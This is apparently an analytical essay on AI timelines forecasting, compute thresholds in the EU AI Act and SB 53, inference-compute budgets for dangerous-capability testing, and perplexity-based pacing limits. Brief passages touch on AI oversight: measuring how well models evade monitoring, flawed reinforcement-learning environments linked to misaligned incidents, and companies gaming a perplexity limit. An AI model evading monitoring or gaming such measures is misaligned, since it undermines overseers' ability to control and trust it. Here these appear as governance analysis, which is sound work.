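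After the Riemann proof, bettors may have updated too much, though it is too early to grade their forecast. In about a week, a real-money market raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Moving from 5% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 19, meaning the Riemann proof would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP is about to be settled as if it isn't. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but also thought the old price was too low. From a starting price of 20%, a ratio of 4 would have been enough to reach 50%.

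Some people responded to the Riemann proof by suggesting that the problem was easier than everyone had thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who accepted this but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected. This is a good reason to distrust confident estimates of how hard any unsolved problem is. It is weaker evidence about AI research in particular, where testing an idea may require expensive experiments and no proof checker can confirm the result.

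Forecasters can't correct for this record just by moving every predicted date earlier. The misses come from one period and probably share a cause, so they are closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones. Forecasters also underestimated what AI could do far more than how quickly it would change the economy. Most were right that it would not yet greatly affect employment or economic output.

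### How the AI Futures Project updated

This year, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has changed both its forecast dates and the evidence it bases them on. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called time horizons a weak basis for their model. Nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its human programmers, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, which is closer to the ability they want to forecast.

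Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then revised their forecasts sharply in November, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI's own work accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

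One of their methods applies Bayes' rule by simulation. They ran their existing model many times, kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and looked at when the AI researcher appeared in them. The median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Matching futures to a 1.7-fold speed-up treats that figure as accurate, but METR's range for the total speed-up was wide. A prior of 4% is odds of 1 to 24, so for a true speed-up of at least 1.7 to become more likely than not, METR's estimate would have to be more than 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one. One rough estimate of one company's progress is hardly that strong as evidence. But the 4% came from a model that may have been wrong, and recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, so the old prior deserves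 less trust than usual. A large update seems justified, but the evidence doesn't support a date as precise as February 2027.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but not that the resulting systems will master every other field. Progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. This objection weakens the 35–65% forecast much more than the 2027 date for an AI researcher. Tadepalli also thinks that more compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, that part of the acceleration will last only as long as Anthropic can keep increasing that compute.

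## What should rules and safety tests assume about budgets?

Unlike forecasters, who can revise an estimate when new facts arrive, lawmakers and safety testers have to decide in advance which models need scrutiny and how hard to test them. Inference compute causes problems both for laws that select models by training compute, as several do, and for safety tests, most of which stop at a budget the tester can afford.

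### What the legal thresholds count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training compute is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts and can't lower it by prompting the model badly in an evaluation. The test also spares small companies. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that such laws largely assume that AI becomes more capable through more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By then, companies were turning to long reasoning at inference time instead.

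Both thresholds count some of the inference that happens during development, but neither counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer its users. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of attempts. The recitals of the EU Act, which explain how to read it, include generating synthetic training data. The EU total therefore includes 10^24 operations that a developer uses to have a model write training text, but not 10^24 operations that a customer uses on one hard problem.

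The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, after considering its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Inference compute could affect that decision indirectly if someone had tested the model at a high budget. SB 53 has no similar provision, though California's Department of Technology has to review the law's definitions every year.

### Can inference compute replace training compute?

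Ord has made two arguments that inference scaling undermines these thresholds, and *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests them against public data. The first is that a developer can train a model below the threshold and compensate by using more compute when the model runs. At the extreme, a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27. The second is that a developer can have a model work at length on many problems, train a new model of similar size on the results, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way. Its search found better moves than its neural network could find alone, and the network then learned to choose those moves directly.

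For the first argument, Ruiloba Portilla combined benchmark runs from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. On GPQA-Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^25 operations reached 70% with 111,300 output tokens, while the best models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

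The two token counts give a slightly lower figure, since 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25, or 2.8 million tokens. Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that the same saving requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

The token counts seem to be totals for the whole test. If each run covered the 198 questions once, the larger models used about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100. Both are far smaller than the millions of tokens that agents use on long tasks.

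Counting tokens also overstates the extra computation in this trade, because each token from a smaller model takes less computation. Suppose the larger model has 100 billion active parameters, and the developer cuts model size and training data in the same proportion. Training compute grows with the product of size and data, so a model with a tenth of the training compute has about 32 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, the larger model needs about 1.1 × 10^14 operations per question and the smaller one about 5.1 × 10^14, which is only 4.5 times as many operations for 14 times as many tokens.

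Training the smaller model saves 9 × 10^24 operations, enough to cover the extra inference on more than 20 billion questions. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would use up that saving in about three weeks, while an attacker who needs a few thousand answers would use almost none of it. So commercial developers have some reason to keep training large models, but that doesn't protect against someone who needs only a few successes.

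Extra tokens can replace only a limited amount of training compute. If replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.16 to 1.4 orders of magnitude more tokens, replacing three would take 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens, and would work only if scores kept rising throughout. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period studied, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. On this evidence, Ord's extreme case looks unlikely, though a jump of one order of magnitude looks quite possible.

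### How far can the data carry this?

The 1.4 figure comes from comparing released models, not from an experiment that varied only training compute. Models with more training compute may also be newer or come from better-funded companies, so some of their advantage may have other causes. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands half an order of magnitude wide, so two models from bands a factor of ten apart could differ in training compute by 3-fold to 32-fold, or 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Dividing 1.16 by those two gaps gives an exchange rate between about 0.8 and 2.3, not counting any error in Epoch AI's estimates for closed models.

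The plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ruiloba Portilla's curves join the average scores of different models at each token count rather than following one model through rising budgets. A weaker model that writes a lot and still fails pulls down the high end of the curve, even though a better model might have kept improving with the same number of tokens. Leading models also score so close to 100% on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME mathematics contest that the curves have to flatten. Finally, Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the runs leave out repeated sampling and filtering. An attacker with a reliable way to check answers would probably spend the money on those methods.

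Some evidence suggests that the plateau is moving. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes older models, which gain from extra compute only up to the most they used per task in training, from newer ones, which keep gaining beyond it. Testers can't treat the training maximum as a natural place to stop with the newer models, as they could have with the older ones, and Tillman expects dangerous-capability tests to become much harder as a result.

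Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train the larger model, which scored higher on every benchmark at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Each model's rate of gain is calculated from only two reasoning settings, so the factor of five is rough.

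Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks, but these results suggest the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each extra token on hard tasks, the smaller one falls further behind as both budgets grow. Training thresholds would then work best for the hardest abilities and worst for moderately hard ones, which a smaller model could reach given enough tokens.

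The data are less reassuring about Ord's second argument. Relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of generating long, high-quality reasoning for training has also been falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla treats both trends as preconditions for a self-improvement loop, not as proof that any company is running one. The EU rule would count the compute used to generate synthetic data in such a loop, so a developer could not keep its total low simply by moving work from training to inference. The rule would be harder to apply if the data came from another company's model.

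### What budget should a safety test allow?

A threshold only determines who has to follow the rules. A safety test then checks whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. The test's budget should match what whoever might misuse the model could spend. A lone criminal might have a few thousand dollars, and a government far more.

Even matching the attacker's budget per attempt isn't enough to rule out success. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. A tester who makes five attempts will see all five fail 95% of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 will almost certainly succeed. Attempts in AISI's security tests with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 each on average, so 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000.

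In general, let the attacker make k attempts, and say the tester wants to be 95% confident that the attacker's overall chance of success is below q. If every test attempt fails, the tester needs

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

attempts. For q = 10%, n is about 28 times k. In the example, the tester would have to watch 28,000 attempts fail, at a cost of about $280,000. Even showing that the attacker has less than an even chance takes more than four times the attacker's budget. Brute force is therefore a poor way to prove that a model is safe against a determined opponent, and hopeless against a government.

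Testers can learn more from each run by recording partial progress, such as how many steps of an attack the model completed, and by checking whether larger budgets still add new successes. AISI says it reports reach and reliability against budget so that it can tell a weak model from a test with too small a budget. If the model is still improving at the highest budget tested, it is sensible to assume that an attacker with a larger budget would get further. On that assumption, a developer can apply its safeguards before any test has shown the model's full ability.

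Rules and safety tests need to assume a separate budget for a developer's own use of a model. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an effort few outside attackers could match. Testing one agent with a few million tokens reveals little about the risks of work on that scale.

The assumed budget should include some extra margin for falling prices, though less than the yearly drop in the price of reaching a given score might suggest. That drop comes mostly from new models, which need their own tests. The margin matters more for models that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw them and users can keep improving the scaffold and running them on cheaper chips.

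### The Deep Think dispute

Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that spends extra compute on reasoning, without its own model card. Developers use model cards to describe a model and report its safety tests. When critics objected, Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the earlier tests should already have covered high compute budgets. He has also called for preparedness frameworks, the companies' rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic high-compute use.

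Brown has a good point if the new product is the same model with more compute. Customers could already have run the original model many times in parallel and combined the answers, so the risk would have existed since the original release. A model card for the expensive version would come months late. It would also encourage developers to test each product at its default setting, which is a poor measure of what an attacker could do with a different budget.

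The argument excuses a missing card only if the developer tested at high budgets and published the results. It fails if the developer trained the model further to use the extra compute, or built a scaffold that outsiders could not easily copy, because tests of the original model would then miss part of the new ability. A workable rule would let an existing safety report cover a later high-compute mode only if the weights were the same and the tests had used at least as large a budget with a comparable scaffold. Otherwise the developer should test again.

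SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law leaves unclear whether changing how long a model reasons counts as modifying it at all, even if the change greatly affects what the model can do.

### What the codes and company frameworks ask for

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, goes further than the Act. Its safety chapter lists adjusting test-time compute among the ways to draw out a model's abilities. Company frameworks mostly describe the aim of testing and leave testers to decide how much compute to use. Companies revise these documents often, so it matters which version a claim refers to.

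| Document | What it asks of testers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Match the elicitation skills of likely misusers and the way people will use the model; allow enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs | How much compute is enough |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses | Whether to go beyond the top setting with thousands of attempts |
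| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | Use enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers | How much money those attackers have |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Give the model scaffolding and other aids that later systems are likely to have | Any inference budget |

None of these sets a minimum in tokens or dollars. That is partly reasonable, since a fixed minimum would soon be out of date and would suit some tasks better than others. But an outsider can't check whether a company followed a rule to use "enough" compute unless the company says how much it used and whether scores were still rising when it stopped. The EU Code comes closest to a usable standard because it ties the test to the misuser's abilities, which a regulator could ask a company to quantify.

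The rules for when to test again have a similar gap. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A mode that used 100 times as much inference compute with the same weights would not have triggered either compute rule, though Anthropic's six-month rule would eventually have led to a new assessment.

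### Would a limit on perplexity do better?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure for comparing companies' models and informing shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the wider case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

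For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(each token, given the ones before it)

A lower pretraining loss is better. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these losses are per token and use natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%, and the 0.76 model about 47%. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in ability.

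Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more chips. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it a much better basis for limits than compute alone. But perplexity doesn't reflect inference compute. Testers measure it on the raw model as it predicts each token of an existing text, without first reasoning, running code or trying again. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, as overfeed.news reports.

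Mowshowitz observes that in OpenAI's own graph, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now. Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity may have produced the graph's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on.

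### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One problem with limiting loss is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

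*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap in index scores between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Inference compute probably contributed too, as it did in Ord's comparison of two Claude models. The scores can't separate the two effects, but a limit on loss would miss both.

Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it any weaker, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example in which a company builds a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z and so is bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other ways to slow development, and harder to game than a promise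 to write a convincing safety case.

The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit would also push companies to rely more on inference, because a company that can't lower its models' loss can still give them more time, more attempts and better scaffolds.

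In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If that carried over to the leading closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would move money and staff from pretraining to whatever the limit still allowed. Ivanov is unsure whether the trend would hold in that case.

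凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would track three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures could reflect gains from inference compute, but only if testers gave the model a large budget. A capability index measured with a low token cap would miss some of the same progress that perplexity misses.

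In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead limit the compute that AI companies spend on making AI more capable, whatever form the work takes. Under such a rule, compute used by 10,000 agents searching for better training methods would probably count even if they were only running inference, but compute used by the same agents to answer customers' questions probably would not. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather the definition count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.
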